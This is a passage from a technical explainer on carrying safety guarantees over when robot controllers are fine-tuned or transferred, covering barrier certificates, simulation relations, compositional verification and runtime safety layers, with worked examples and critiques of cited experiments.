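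Neither of the two studies of pretrained robot models measured whether fine-tuning erased safe behaviour. A robot that forgets how to place objects may become safer because it attempts less, or more dangerous because it drops what it is holding. An engineer who fine-tunes such a model should therefore count collisions, drops and excessive contact forces on the old tasks before and after the update.

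## Carrying a formal safety proof over to the new task

Counting collisions before and after an update shows how a controller behaves in the situations that came up in testing. A formal proof covers every state in a region, including those never tested, but only for one controller on one system. When either changes, the engineer can construct a new proof, which can take hours even for a pendulum with two state variables, or try to reuse parts of the old one.

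### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate $B$ assigns a number to every state. Let $f(x,k(x))$ be the next state when the controller $k$ acts in state $x$. The certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

1. $B(x)\le 0$ for every possible starting state.
2. $B(x)>0$ for every unsafe state.
3. $B(f(x,k(x)))\le B(x)$ for every state.

The value is zero or less at the start and never rises, so it never becomes positive. Unsafe states all have positive values, so the system never enters them. This argument holds for a run of any length, whereas the probabilistic bounds for zero-shot transfer weaken as a run gets longer.

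The braking car has a simple certificate. When it starts braking, the gap to the obstacle is $g=30$ m and its speed is $v=20$ m/s. Let

$$B(g,v)=\frac{v^2}{16}-g$$

which is the stopping distance on a dry road minus the gap. At the start, $B=25-30=-5$. In a crash, the gap is zero while the car is still moving, so $B$ is positive. Full braking shortens the stopping distance and the gap by the same amount, so $B$ stays at −5 until the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

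On the wet road, the first two conditions still hold because they don't involve the dynamics. The third fails because $v^2/16$ falls by only half a metre for every metre the car travels, so $B$ rises from −5 to 10 by the time of impact. So if a transfer changes only the dynamics or the controller, the engineer has to recheck only the third condition.

A certificate can also leave room for such changes. The function $v^2/14-g$ is based on braking at only 7 m/s², so it remains valid on any road where the brakes achieve at least that much. But it certifies fewer starting states. At 20 m/s, the gap must be at least 28.6 m instead of 25 m.

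### From sample points to every state

For more complicated systems, the certificate is often a neural network, and the training program checks it at a finite number of sample points. A Lipschitz constant extends the result to the states in between, because a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes between two states by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

Suppose a condition requires some quantity to be zero or less everywhere. If the quantity has a Lipschitz constant of 4 and is at most −0.05 at every sample, it can't rise above zero within $0.05/4=0.0125$ of any sample. The condition therefore holds everywhere if every state is that close to a sample.

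If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, each sample covers a square of side 0.025. A square of side 2 then needs $80\times80=6{,}400$ samples. The same spacing in six dimensions needs $80^6\approx2.6\times10^{11}$ samples, which would take three days to check at a million per second. At that rate, covering the 12 variables that describe a drone's motion would take about two billion years.

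The third condition needs a margin too, which I call $\eta$ here, as the certificate papers do. One workable form is to require $B(f(x,k(x)))\le-\eta$ whenever $B(x)\le0$. This prevents $B$ from becoming positive, and a system at rest can satisfy it. A system that keeps running in a bounded region can't satisfy the stricter requirement that $B$ fall by at least $\eta$ at every step, because $B$ would eventually have to fall below its lowest possible value.

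The samples are close enough if every state lies within $\varepsilon$ of a sample and $L_B L_f\,\varepsilon\le\eta$, where $L_B$ is the Lipschitz constant of the certificate and $L_f$ is that of one step of the controlled system.

### Training a new certificate for the same controller

The least ambitious transfer keeps the controller and looks for a new certificate, using the old one as a guide. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Transfer Learning for Barrier Certificates*, train two networks for this. The first is the new certificate $B_{\text{new}}$. The second, a discriminator $D$, receives a single certificate value and estimates the probability that it came from the old certificate. Their losses are

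$$\ell_B=-\log D\big(B_{\text{new}}(x)\big)+L_{\text{new}}$$

$$\ell_D=-\log\big(1-D(B_{\text{new}}(x))\big)-\log D\big(B_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

The new certificate thus learns values that resemble the old ones, while the term $L_{\text{new}}$, its Lipschitz constant, keeps it smooth enough for the sampling argument. The three conditions determine when training stops but don't appear in the losses. Once the first two hold, the program trains on the samples that violate the third.

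The source system was an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to keep upright, with a mass and length of 1. The training time grew with the change:

| Target mass | Target length | Training iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 600 | 7 min |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2,458 | 19 min |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 3,689 | 25 min |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 7,000 | 30 min |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | did not converge | – |

Making a certificate from scratch took about 50 minutes on average, and the share of that time saved by transferring one instead fell from 86% to 40% as the pendulum changed. For an electric motor, which also has two state variables, the transfer took 5 minutes instead of about 35.

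The proof has gaps. The paper uses the version of the third condition in which $B$ falls by a fixed margin at every step, which can't hold indefinitely. Its validity check also uses only the certificate's Lipschitz constant for all three conditions. For the pendulum with mass 1.2 and length 1.1, the check passes because $1.9\times0.001=0.0019$ is below the margin of 0.002. For the workable version of the third condition, a value of $L_f=1.1$ would raise 0.0019 to 0.0021, above the margin, so the samples would have to be slightly closer together. Someone would also have to confirm that the trained network meets that condition at the samples.

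If training doesn't converge, the controller may be unsafe on the new system, in which case no certificate exists, or training may have failed to find a certificate that does exist. The engineer should therefore look for a crash in simulation before rejecting the controller.

### Keeping the certificate and changing the controller

If the old controller is unsafe on the new system, the engineer can keep the certificate and train a controller to fit it. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, do this with an inverse dynamics model, a network that finds the action needed to reach a desired next state. The method needs simulators of both systems, which must share the same state variables, starting states and unsafe states:

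1. Divide the state space into cells of width $\epsilon$ and use the centre of each cell as a sample $x_i$.
2. At each sample, simulate one step of the source system under the old controller $k$.
3. Train a new controller $\hat k$ to bring the target system to the same next state.
4. Stop when the controller passes a validity check.

With $\hat f$ for the target's dynamics and $N$ samples, the training loss is

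$$\ell=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f(x_i,k(x_i))-\hat f(x_i,\hat k(x_i))\big\|_2^2$$

A small average loss isn't enough for a proof, so the check uses the largest mismatch $E$ at any sample:

$$L_B\Big(L_\dagger\frac{\epsilon}{2}+E\Big)\le\eta$$

The constant $L_\dagger$ is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two controlled systems. It limits how much the mismatch can grow between a sample and the edge of its cell, so the expression in brackets bounds the mismatch in every state. Multiplying this bound by $L_B$ limits how much higher the certificate's value can be at the target's next state than at the source's. The old proof leaves a margin of $\eta$, so the third condition still holds on the target system if the increase is at most $\eta$.

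The paper tests three transfers. The check values below follow from its reported constants:

| System | State variables | Change | Left side of check | Margin $\eta$ | Transfer time | Time from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Mass and length from 1 to 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0.076 | 3 min | 1.5–2 h |
| Electric motor | 2 | Resistance up 20%, inductance up 10% | 0.014 | 0.021 | 1.5 min | 30–45 min |
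| Drone | 4 | Every action has the opposite effect | 0.055 | 0.1 | 2 min | 6 h |

The pendulum is the only system for which the 2023 method found no certificate. The target pendulum's moment of inertia is 3.4 times the source's, so the old controller's torques have much less effect on it. In simulation, the old controller let the target pendulum enter the unsafe set, which probably explains why the 2023 method failed.

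The drone's change is simpler than it looks. The old controller steers it into the unsafe set, but the correct solution is to reverse the sign of every action. The model is also very simple, describing position and velocity along two axes and leaving out tilt, so the result provides little evidence about a real drone with a new payload.

The margins have the same problem as in the 2023 paper. The pendulum's certificate $B$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on a square of side $\pi/2$, so its values can differ by at most 3.14. If $B$ fell by the reported margin of 0.076 at every step, its total drop would exceed 3.14 after 42 steps, or 0.42 seconds, so the margin can't hold in every state. The validity check also works with the alternative third condition, but the source certificates would need a new check against that condition.

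### When the target system can't copy the source

If a car is 25% heavier, the old braking force slows it by 6.4 m/s² instead of 8. If the brakes and tyres can provide 25% more force, the inverse model can learn to brake harder, and the old certificate applies again. On the wet road, the tyres can't slow the car by more than 4 m/s², whatever the controller does. At 20 decisions a second, each braking step leaves the car 0.2 m/s faster than the source car. More training can't remove this mismatch, so the check keeps failing.

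If the check fails because the term with $\epsilon$ is too large, smaller cells help. If $E$ is too large, more training may help. If the target system physically can't reach the required states, it needs a new certificate and perhaps a smaller set of permitted starting states, such as only those with lower speeds.

A failed check doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe. The method requires the target to reproduce the source's next state, although any next state with a low enough value would satisfy the certificate. For example, a car that brakes harder than the source car has a mismatch, even though it stops sooner.

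### How much faster the transfers were

According to the reported times, transferring the certificate with an inverse model was 30 to 40 times as fast as starting over for the pendulum, 20 to 30 times for the motor and 180 times for the drone. These measured savings are rough because the times from scratch are approximate and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

The speedup also depends on the baseline. In the 2023 paper, a new pendulum certificate took about 50 minutes, partly because the researchers used a faster method to estimate Lipschitz constants. A three-minute transfer is about 17 times as fast as that. The transfer times also exclude the time needed to make the source certificate, which reduces the saving if the engineer makes that certificate only to transfer it.

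### Following the source system within a fixed distance

Both certificate methods require the two systems to have the same state variables. Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) drop this requirement in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*. They compare only outputs, the quantities that matter to the engineer, such as a car's position. They aim to keep the target's output within a distance $\epsilon$ of the source's, whichever controller the source uses.

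A simulation relation is a set of matched pairs, each with one target state and one source state. It has three properties:

- Every starting state of the source has a matching starting state of the target.
- The outputs of a matched pair differ by at most $\epsilon$.
- For every matched pair and every source action, some target action leads to another matched pair.

The two systems start as a matched pair and stay matched after every step, so their outputs never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If the source car always stays more than 2 cm from an obstacle and $\epsilon$ is 2 cm, the target car can't hit it. The same reasoning works for any safety rule about the outputs, and the engineer doesn't have to write the rule down before the transfer.

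The method trains two networks. A classifier $V$ gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and pairs with a score of at least 0.5 count as matched if their outputs are also close enough. An interface network $K$ computes the target's action from both states and the source's action. A simulation of the source system must therefore run alongside the target system during operation.

The interface network minimises the mean squared difference between the two systems' next outputs. Three parts of the classifier's cross-entropy loss push the score towards 1 for pairs needed at the start, pairs whose next outputs will be close, and pairs that follow a matched one. The fourth part pushes the score towards 0 for pairs whose next outputs will be too far apart. Training switches between the two networks every 500 iterations.

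The validity checks again use Lipschitz constants. At the samples, the next outputs must differ by less than $\epsilon-\gamma$, and the margin $\gamma$ has to cover the states in between:

$$L_h\Big(L_x\frac{e}{2}+L_uL_K\max\Big(\frac{e}{2},\frac{\hat e}{2}\Big)\Big)+L_{\hat h}\Big(L_{\hat x}\frac{e}{2}+L_{\hat u}\frac{\hat e}{2}\Big)\le\gamma$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the sample spacings for states and source actions. The constants $L_x$ and $L_u$ bound how strongly the target's state and action affect its next state, and $L_h$ bounds how strongly its state affects its output. Constants with a hat are the same bounds for the source, and $L_K$ is the corresponding constant for the interface network. Two further checks ensure that the classifier's score can't change too much between samples.

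### What the simulation-relation experiments establish

In the first experiment, a car model with five state variables had to follow one with three. Training took 20 minutes, with $\epsilon=0.02$. In the second, a double pendulum with four state variables had to follow a single pendulum with two, and training took 12 hours. The paper doesn't report how long it would take to design either target controller from scratch, so the experiments don't show whether the transfer saved time. But one successful relation would work for every later controller for the same source system.

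The reported constants satisfy the checks. For the car, the left side of the inequality above is about 0.0022, well below $\gamma=0.016$. But the checks assume that the samples cover all the relevant pairs, and the reported sample counts are far too small for that:

| Target system | Reported samples | Samples for a full grid at the reported spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $5\times10^{7}$ | about $4\times10^{21}$ |
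| Double pendulum | $1.5\times10^{6}$ | about $9\times10^{8}$ |

One of the conditions also cannot be met as printed. It requires the score of a matched pair to rise by a margin $\eta$ at every step, but no score can exceed 1. In the car experiment, $\eta$ is 0.3 and the condition applies to scores of 0.8 and above, so the next score would have to be at least 1.1. Requiring the next score to be at least $0.5+\eta$ would remove the contradiction but make one of the checks twice as strict. The car would still pass, but the double pendulum would narrowly fail, at 0.11 against a limit of 0.1.

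Another problem with the car experiment is that the interface network's loss can't train it to steer. In the printed model, steering and acceleration change the car's position only after a delay of at least one step, but the loss covers only the next step, so it doesn't depend on the network's actions. The reported Lipschitz constant of $8.32\times10^{-5}$ fits this explanation, because it means the network's output varies by only about 0.001 over the whole range of inputs. That is far too little to follow a source car that sometimes turns left and sometimes turns right.

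Nadali and colleagues plot individual runs, which are evidence about those runs but do not prove safety for every possible run. Even a complete proof for the double pendulum would not cover the second joint, because the output includes only the angle and speed of the first.

A simulation relation may still exist even if training doesn't converge. Nadali and colleagues say training typically fails to converge when the two systems are fundamentally different. They also say the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which restricts the method to small systems.

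### Reusing part of a network's verification

Sometimes the vehicle stays the same and only the network changes, for example after fine-tuning on new camera images. Cheng and Yan, in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, consider two such changes: new weights and a wider range of inputs. They derive conditions under which the engineer has to analyse only a small part of the new network. The conditions reuse three products of the earlier verification:

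- A state abstraction is a simple set, such as a box, that contains all the values a layer can produce. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first three of ten layers. If the new third layer's outputs stay inside the old box, the old proof for the other seven layers still applies.
- A network abstraction is a simpler model whose possible outputs include all those of the original network. If they also include those of the fine-tuned network, any safety property of the simpler model carries over.
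- A Lipschitz constant helps with new inputs. Suppose the old proof keeps a steering target at least 0.3 m from the road edge, and the constant is 4. If every new input lies within 0.05 of an old one, the target moves by at most 0.2 m and stays at least 0.1 m from the edge.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A new network that doesn't meet them may still be safe, but the engineer has to verify more of it. SafeAdapt instead restricts fine-tuning in advance to a certified region of weights, so that the old proof remains valid.

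Cheng and Yan tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network uses a camera image to pick a point to steer towards. Such proofs concern only a network's inputs and outputs, so they don't show that the vehicle stays safe under new dynamics.

### Building a new task from verified parts

When a new task consists of familiar parts in a new order, the engineer can verify each part once. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car, in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

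Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which specify the car's permitted position, heading and speed. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

If the car starts in the first segment's entry region, it safely reaches the end of that segment, which puts it in the entry region of the second, and so on. The proof therefore covers any sequence of the five segments, and a new sequence needs no further verification. There are $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, possible sequences of ten segments.

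The car adjusts its steering ten times a second using 21 laser distance measurements. One network drives the 90-degree turns and the straights, and another drives the 120-degree turns. Other networks predict the current segment from the laser measurements and select which network drives. They sometimes select the wrong one when a turn is still far away, so the proof has to cover the whole system, including these errors.

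Verification works by calculating a set that contains every state the car could reach. The set has to be slightly too large at each step, and these errors build up, so verifying a long track in one piece is impractical. Splitting the track also made training easier. None of the single networks that Ivanov and colleagues trained on an entire track completed a lap safely.

Verifying even short segments took a lot of computation. The researchers split each turn's entry region into 1,000 smaller regions, each of which took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn. The total for the four turns was about 36,500 hours, or around 19 days on their 80-core machine if every calculation used one core and all the cores stayed busy. Most of this computing time was due to the uncertain delay, up to 0.1 s, before the controller can react to a new segment. Without that uncertainty, each turn needed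 only 20 regions and the total was about 208 hours.

The proof also covers only a narrow range of entries. The algorithm found an entry region that is 8 cm wide, spans about a third of a degree in heading, and fixes the speed at 2.4 m/s. The regions used for verification were only slightly larger, so the proof doesn't apply to a car that starts from rest.

If verification fails, the engineer has to retrain the controllers or choose different regions. Ivanov and colleagues repeated the process three or four times with different rewards before it succeeded. A heavier car or a more slippery floor would require new proofs for all the segments. Adding a sixth kind of segment could too, because the networks that recognise segments would need retraining, and the proof for each old segment depends on those networks.

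### Reusing a map of safe controllers

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, divide the state space into finitely many cells and the possible controllers into finitely many groups. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, follows a linear rule $u=Kx+b$ in each region of the state space, and each group contains similar rules. The method calculates which cells the system could reach from each cell under each group.

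The result is a map showing which groups of rules are safe in each cell. For example, suppose there are two groups. In one cell, the second group could lead to an obstacle, so only the first is safe there. In another cell, both groups could lead to the obstacle, so the system must avoid that cell. The method trains a separate network for each cell, or one network for several cells that share a group of rules. After each update, it adjusts the weights so that the network stays within a safe group. Finally, it combines the networks into one controller.

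The map of which cells the system can reach depends on the dynamics but not on the goal, so new dynamics would require a new map. For a new goal with the same obstacles, an engineer could keep the map and retrain only the networks that need to behave differently. The new controller would avoid the obstacles from the start, because the safety guarantee comes from the restriction on its weights. Whether it reaches the goal depends on how well training goes, so that needs separate verification.

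## Adding a runtime safety layer that does not depend on the transferred controller

An engineer can add a runtime safety layer instead of verifying each new set of weights. The layer checks the controller's actions during operation, whatever network produces them. It resembles a teacher that intervenes during training, but it stays active after training ends. The engineer can fine-tune the controller without changing the layer, as long as the dynamics, the sensors and the safety requirement stay the same.

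### Switching to a simple trusted controller

The Simplex design combines an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified fallback. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapt it to neural controllers. Every control cycle has these steps:

1. The neural controller proposes an action.
2. A decision module predicts the state one time step later.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the system executes the proposed action.
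4. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can guarantee safety. In one of the paper's simulations, a small rover must reach a target among obstacles. Its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², turns to a safe heading and drives on. The rover needs 0.2 m to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. It must also keep a clearance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for the gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

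In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control once it takes over. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the network when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The wide gap between this threshold and the one that triggers the fallback prevents rapid switching.

The researchers also retrain the network while the fallback drives. At each step, the program simulates the action the network would have taken and penalises that action if it is unrecoverable. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. The share of runs with an unrecoverable proposal had fallen from 10% to 0.8%, and the share that reached the target had risen from 86.5% to 97%.

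### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier-based filter leaves the neural controller's safe actions unchanged and corrects only the unsafe ones. It uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. (Barrier certificates use the opposite sign.) This function determines which actions are safe in each state, rather than certifying one controller.

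At every control cycle, the filter measures the state, calculates $h$ and solves a small optimisation problem:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{\tilde a}\;\tfrac12\|\tilde a-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)\,\tilde a\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

Here $a$ is the controller's action, $f$ describes how the system moves without any action, and $g$ describes the effect of an action. The first term of the condition is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at $h=0$, so the safety margin $h$ may shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

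Suppose $h$ is the distance between a gripper and the edge of a bottle's safety zone, and $\alpha(h)=2h$. The gripper may approach at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 5 cm away. If the controller commands 0.3 m/s towards the bottle and 0.1 m/s sideways at a distance of 10 cm, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

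Such filters can be too cautious. In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) point out that the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so it may keep a vehicle much further from obstacles than it needs to be. Their version multiplies $\alpha$ by a positive factor that a network learns to adjust to the surroundings. In the example, a factor of 2 would allow the gripper to approach at 0.4 m/s from 10 cm away. The safety proof holds for any positive factor that varies smoothly enough, but it requires known dynamics.

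*VLSA* (2025) describes AEGIS, a barrier filter for vision-language-action models. AEGIS uses the camera images and the written instruction to locate the most critical obstacle, and it leaves the action unchanged if it identifies no risk. These models often predict a sequence of actions at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for them, argues that filtering each action separately suits them poorly and proposes a filter that adjusts the whole sequence together.

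### Restricting the controller to safe actions

ATACOM, which Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, analyse in detail, converts every command from the controller into a safe action. For a constraint $k(s)\le 0$, it introduces a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$, the room left before the limit, so that $k(s)+\mu=0$. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. As long as the system moves along the surface, it stays safe. At every control cycle, the layer does the following:

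1. It calculates the slack for each constraint.
2. It uses the dynamics to calculate how an action would change each constraint, and how the constraint would change without one.
3. It finds the directions of motion that stay on the surface.
4. It converts the controller's command $u$ into motion in those directions and adds two corrections:

$$\begin{bmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J_u^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J_u^{\dagger}c+B_u u$$

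The system executes $u_s$, while $u_\mu$ adjusts the slack. The columns of $B_u$ are the permitted directions, and $J_u^{\dagger}$ converts a desired change in the constraints into an action. The first term cancels the drift $\psi$, the change that would occur without any action. The second term, whose strength is set by $\lambda$, returns the system to the surface if a disturbance has pushed it off by $c=k(s)+\mu$.

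In the simplest case, a single joint moves at the commanded speed and has one position limit. If the slack changes at the rate $10\mu u_\mu$, the joint moves at

$$\frac{10\mu}{\sqrt{1+(10\mu)^2}}$$

times the commanded speed. This is 99.5% with 1 radian of slack, 71% with 0.1 and 10% with 0.01. The joint slows down as it approaches the limit, and no command can push it past.

A barrier filter leaves safe actions unchanged, but ATACOM changes every action at least slightly, so the same command produces a different action if the constraints change. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this can make training fail when the system learns its constraints at the same time as its controller. An engineer should therefore finalize the constraints before fine-tuning a controller behind ATACOM.

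The proof assumes that the dynamics are known, the constraints are smooth, and the number of constraints at their limits at once doesn't exceed the number of independent controls. Even then, a safe action may not exist if the actuators are too weak. With bounded disturbances, violations can still occur, but the theory limits their size.

### The Octo air-hockey experiment

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) combined ATACOM with Octo, a robot model pretrained on many tasks. A robot arm had to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal while keeping the tool at its end on the table surface, the rest of the arm clear of the table, and every joint within its limits.

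The researchers fine-tuned Octo by imitation, both in simulation and in the real world. The demonstrations were safe, but the expert controller that produced them did not use ATACOM. Octo received a written instruction, an image of the goal, and the positions and velocities of the joints and the puck. It output a velocity for the tool in the plane of the table, which a standard calculation converted into joint velocities. The robot executed these directly in one version, while in the other ATACOM first mapped them to safe joint velocities.

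The researchers tested successive checkpoints of the fine-tuned model on the physical robot. With the safety layer, the robot violated no constraint at any checkpoint, and its success rate rose steadily with further fine-tuning. Without the layer, it succeeded less often and violated the constraints heavily, increasingly so with more fine-tuning. Tölle and colleagues say these violations hurt its performance.

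Safe demonstrations alone therefore did not make the fine-tuned model safe. Imitation training penalises differences from the expert's actions, but it doesn't measure the distance to the table or to a joint limit. A small error in a velocity command may barely affect the training loss but still drive the arm into the table. The model may also reach situations that the demonstrations never covered.

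Later that year, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, repeated the comparison in simulation, with 500 episodes. Again, only the model with the layer stayed within the constraints throughout fine-tuning, but this time both versions had similar success rates. The evidence that the layer prevents violations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves performance.

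The follow-up also tested the layer on a different robot with a different model, π0, fine-tuned on about 300 demonstrations of picking up objects. Spheres approximated the arm and boxes the obstacles. Every run with the layer was safe. Without it, the arm frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two. The average success rate was similar with and without the layer. It rose in the easiest task, because the gripper no longer hit the table and lined up better with the fruit, but fell noticeably in the hardest. Successful runs with the layer took 25 s on average instead of 23 s, and 30 s instead of 23 s in the medium task.

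### What to redo when the task changes

The layer still depends on the task, even though it doesn't depend on the controller's weights. Suppose the braking car has a Simplex layer whose fallback brakes fully and whose model assumes the dry-road deceleration of 8 m/s². On the wet road, the neural controller starts braking 30 m from the obstacle, which passes the layer's check. The check first fails at 20 m, and the fallback then commands full braking. The car is already braking fully, so it hits the obstacle at the same speed as it would without the layer.

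With the correct deceleration of 4 m/s² and 20 decisions a second, the fallback takes over at 50 to 51 m and stops the car in time. If the engineer keeps this setting on the dry road, the fallback brakes about 25 m earlier than necessary. The layer therefore needs either a measurement of the road surface or the most cautious setting everywhere. This is less of a problem for many robot arms because, according to Tölle and colleagues, most tasks for these models require only a model of the arm's geometry.

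The sensors also have to suit the new task. The rover's sensors have a range of 2 m, but at 2.5 m/s it would need 2.16 m to stop with the required clearance, so it would need longer-range sensors to drive at that speed. New lighting or unfamiliar objects could cause a camera-based layer such as AEGIS to miss an obstacle and let a dangerous action through.

New objects need new constraints, and so do new body shapes, such as a drone with a slung payload. In the π0 experiment, the researchers drew the boxes around obstacles themselves so that the boxes would be reliable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes complex shapes with learned distance functions, and these functions also have to match the new objects.

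Language models cannot yet do this work reliably. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) asked eleven vision-language models whether images of a robot showed a violation of a written constraint. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of the violations.

Finally, the fallback has to work on the new system. If a drone carries a heavier payload, its fallback must command more thrust to hover. Correcting the thrust may not be enough, because the heavier drone also needs more room to stop, which shrinks the recoverable region.

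### Tests across tasks, models and constraints

A safety layer can prevent every collision and still stop the robot from completing its task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested an AEGIS-based barrier filter on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. Each task success figure in the table is based on 20 runs, and every model was fine-tuned on the same number of demonstrations.

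| Demonstrations | Filter | Collision-free runs | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no blocking obstacle | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

None of the 240 filtered runs in the table had a collision, so the average collision rate under these conditions is probably below about 1.3%. But the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations of direct paths had not covered, and π0.5 rarely recovered from them. Training on more varied paths largely solved this problem, and the benefit carried over between tasks. After training on 100 demonstrations of avoiding obstacles in the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer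 task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary demonstrations alone.

Training on varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. Without the filter, the two versions of π0.5 trained on them avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs of the sponge task. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

AEGIS was less reliable in simulation. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for π0.5 on four object-handling tasks, each at two safety levels. AEGIS raised the average collision avoidance rate from 23% to about 75%, but the rate in individual settings ranged from 32% to 100%. Average task success rose from 54% to 80%, probably because collisions had often interrupted the task. A barrier proof covers only the obstacles and robot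 parts included in the safety layer's model, so a filter with a formal guarantee can still allow many collisions.

Tabbara and colleagues tried to avoid rebuilding the layer for each new constraint. They trained a single filter that receives camera images and a written constraint, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. A learned critic estimates how close the proposed action will eventually bring the robot to a violation. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and picks the one closest to the original that the critic accepts. The researchers compared this shared filter with separate filters for each object, in 50 simulated scenes per task:

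| Task | Filter | Scenes with a collision | Task success | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | None | 76% | 100% | – |
| Moving a block | One per object | 56% | 54% | 19% |
| Moving a block | Shared | 46% | 40% | 18% |
| Wiping a table | None | 84% | 62% | – |
| Wiping a table | One per object | 58% | 6% | 18% |
| Wiping a table | Shared | 72% | 6% | 13% |

The shared filter reduced collisions but still left far too many, and it almost stopped the robot from wiping the table. Even with exact object positions, collisions occurred in 46% of the block-moving scenes and 48% of the wiping scenes, so poor vision wasn't the only cause. In a separate test that steered the arm towards a forbidden object, replacing the familiar objects with new ones raised the collision rate in the block-moving task from 26% to 52%.

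### Whether the controller itself has to be safe

Anisimov and colleagues, among other critics, worry that a runtime filter merely hides forgetting. An experiment by Phan and colleagues supports a related concern about training with a filter active. They trained inverted-pendulum controllers for a million steps. Whenever a controller proposed an unrecoverable action, the program executed the fallback's action instead and used it as the training example. In tests without the fallback, these controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average.

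During training, other controllers received a penalty for each unrecoverable action they proposed, and the fallback then ended the episode safely. These controllers proposed no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Both results held for two different training algorithms. A layer can therefore prevent accidents during training while the controller still learns to avoid unrecoverable actions, if the training data include the proposals that the layer rejected.

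Defenders of runtime layers reply that the safety requirement applies to the whole system. If the car stops in time, it doesn't matter whether the network or the fallback braked. The layer is also easier to verify. The rover's switching rule is a single inequality about speed and distance, far simpler to check than the F1/10 car's networks. Tölle and colleagues add that known geometric constraints are easy to enforce directly, but teaching them to a controller through demonstrations could take an unreasonable amount of data.

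The same layer can also protect the system during training and after a return to the old task, if it has the right settings for each. Liu and colleagues kept ATACOM on while they fine-tuned a controller on a real air-hockey robot, and report that the fine-tuning was safe.

The disagreement matters because real layers sometimes fail. Suppose the old controller proposes a dangerous action in 1% of episodes and the layer misses 5% of these. The system then has an accident in 0.05% of episodes. If fine-tuning raises that 1% to 40%, the accident rate rises to 2%, although the layer hasn't changed. With a perfect layer, both accident rates would be zero and the loss of safe behaviour would affect only performance.

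Logging the layer's interventions can reveal this loss. If they become more frequent after fine-tuning while the task and the layer stay the same, the controller has probably become less safe. A low intervention rate is weaker evidence of safety, because the layer may be missing dangers. When Tabbara and colleagues introduced unfamiliar objects in the wiping task, the filter apparently intervened less often, yet collisions with forbidden objects rose from 38% to 56%.

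## Testing the transferred controller before release

A runtime layer can hide unsafe behaviour, so the engineer should test the transferred controller with and without the layer. Testing should start with harmless tests that require few resources. The engineer states the requirement, repeats the old safety tests, tests the conditions that changed, searches for failures, and only then runs supervised trials on the real system.

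### From the requirement to supervised trials

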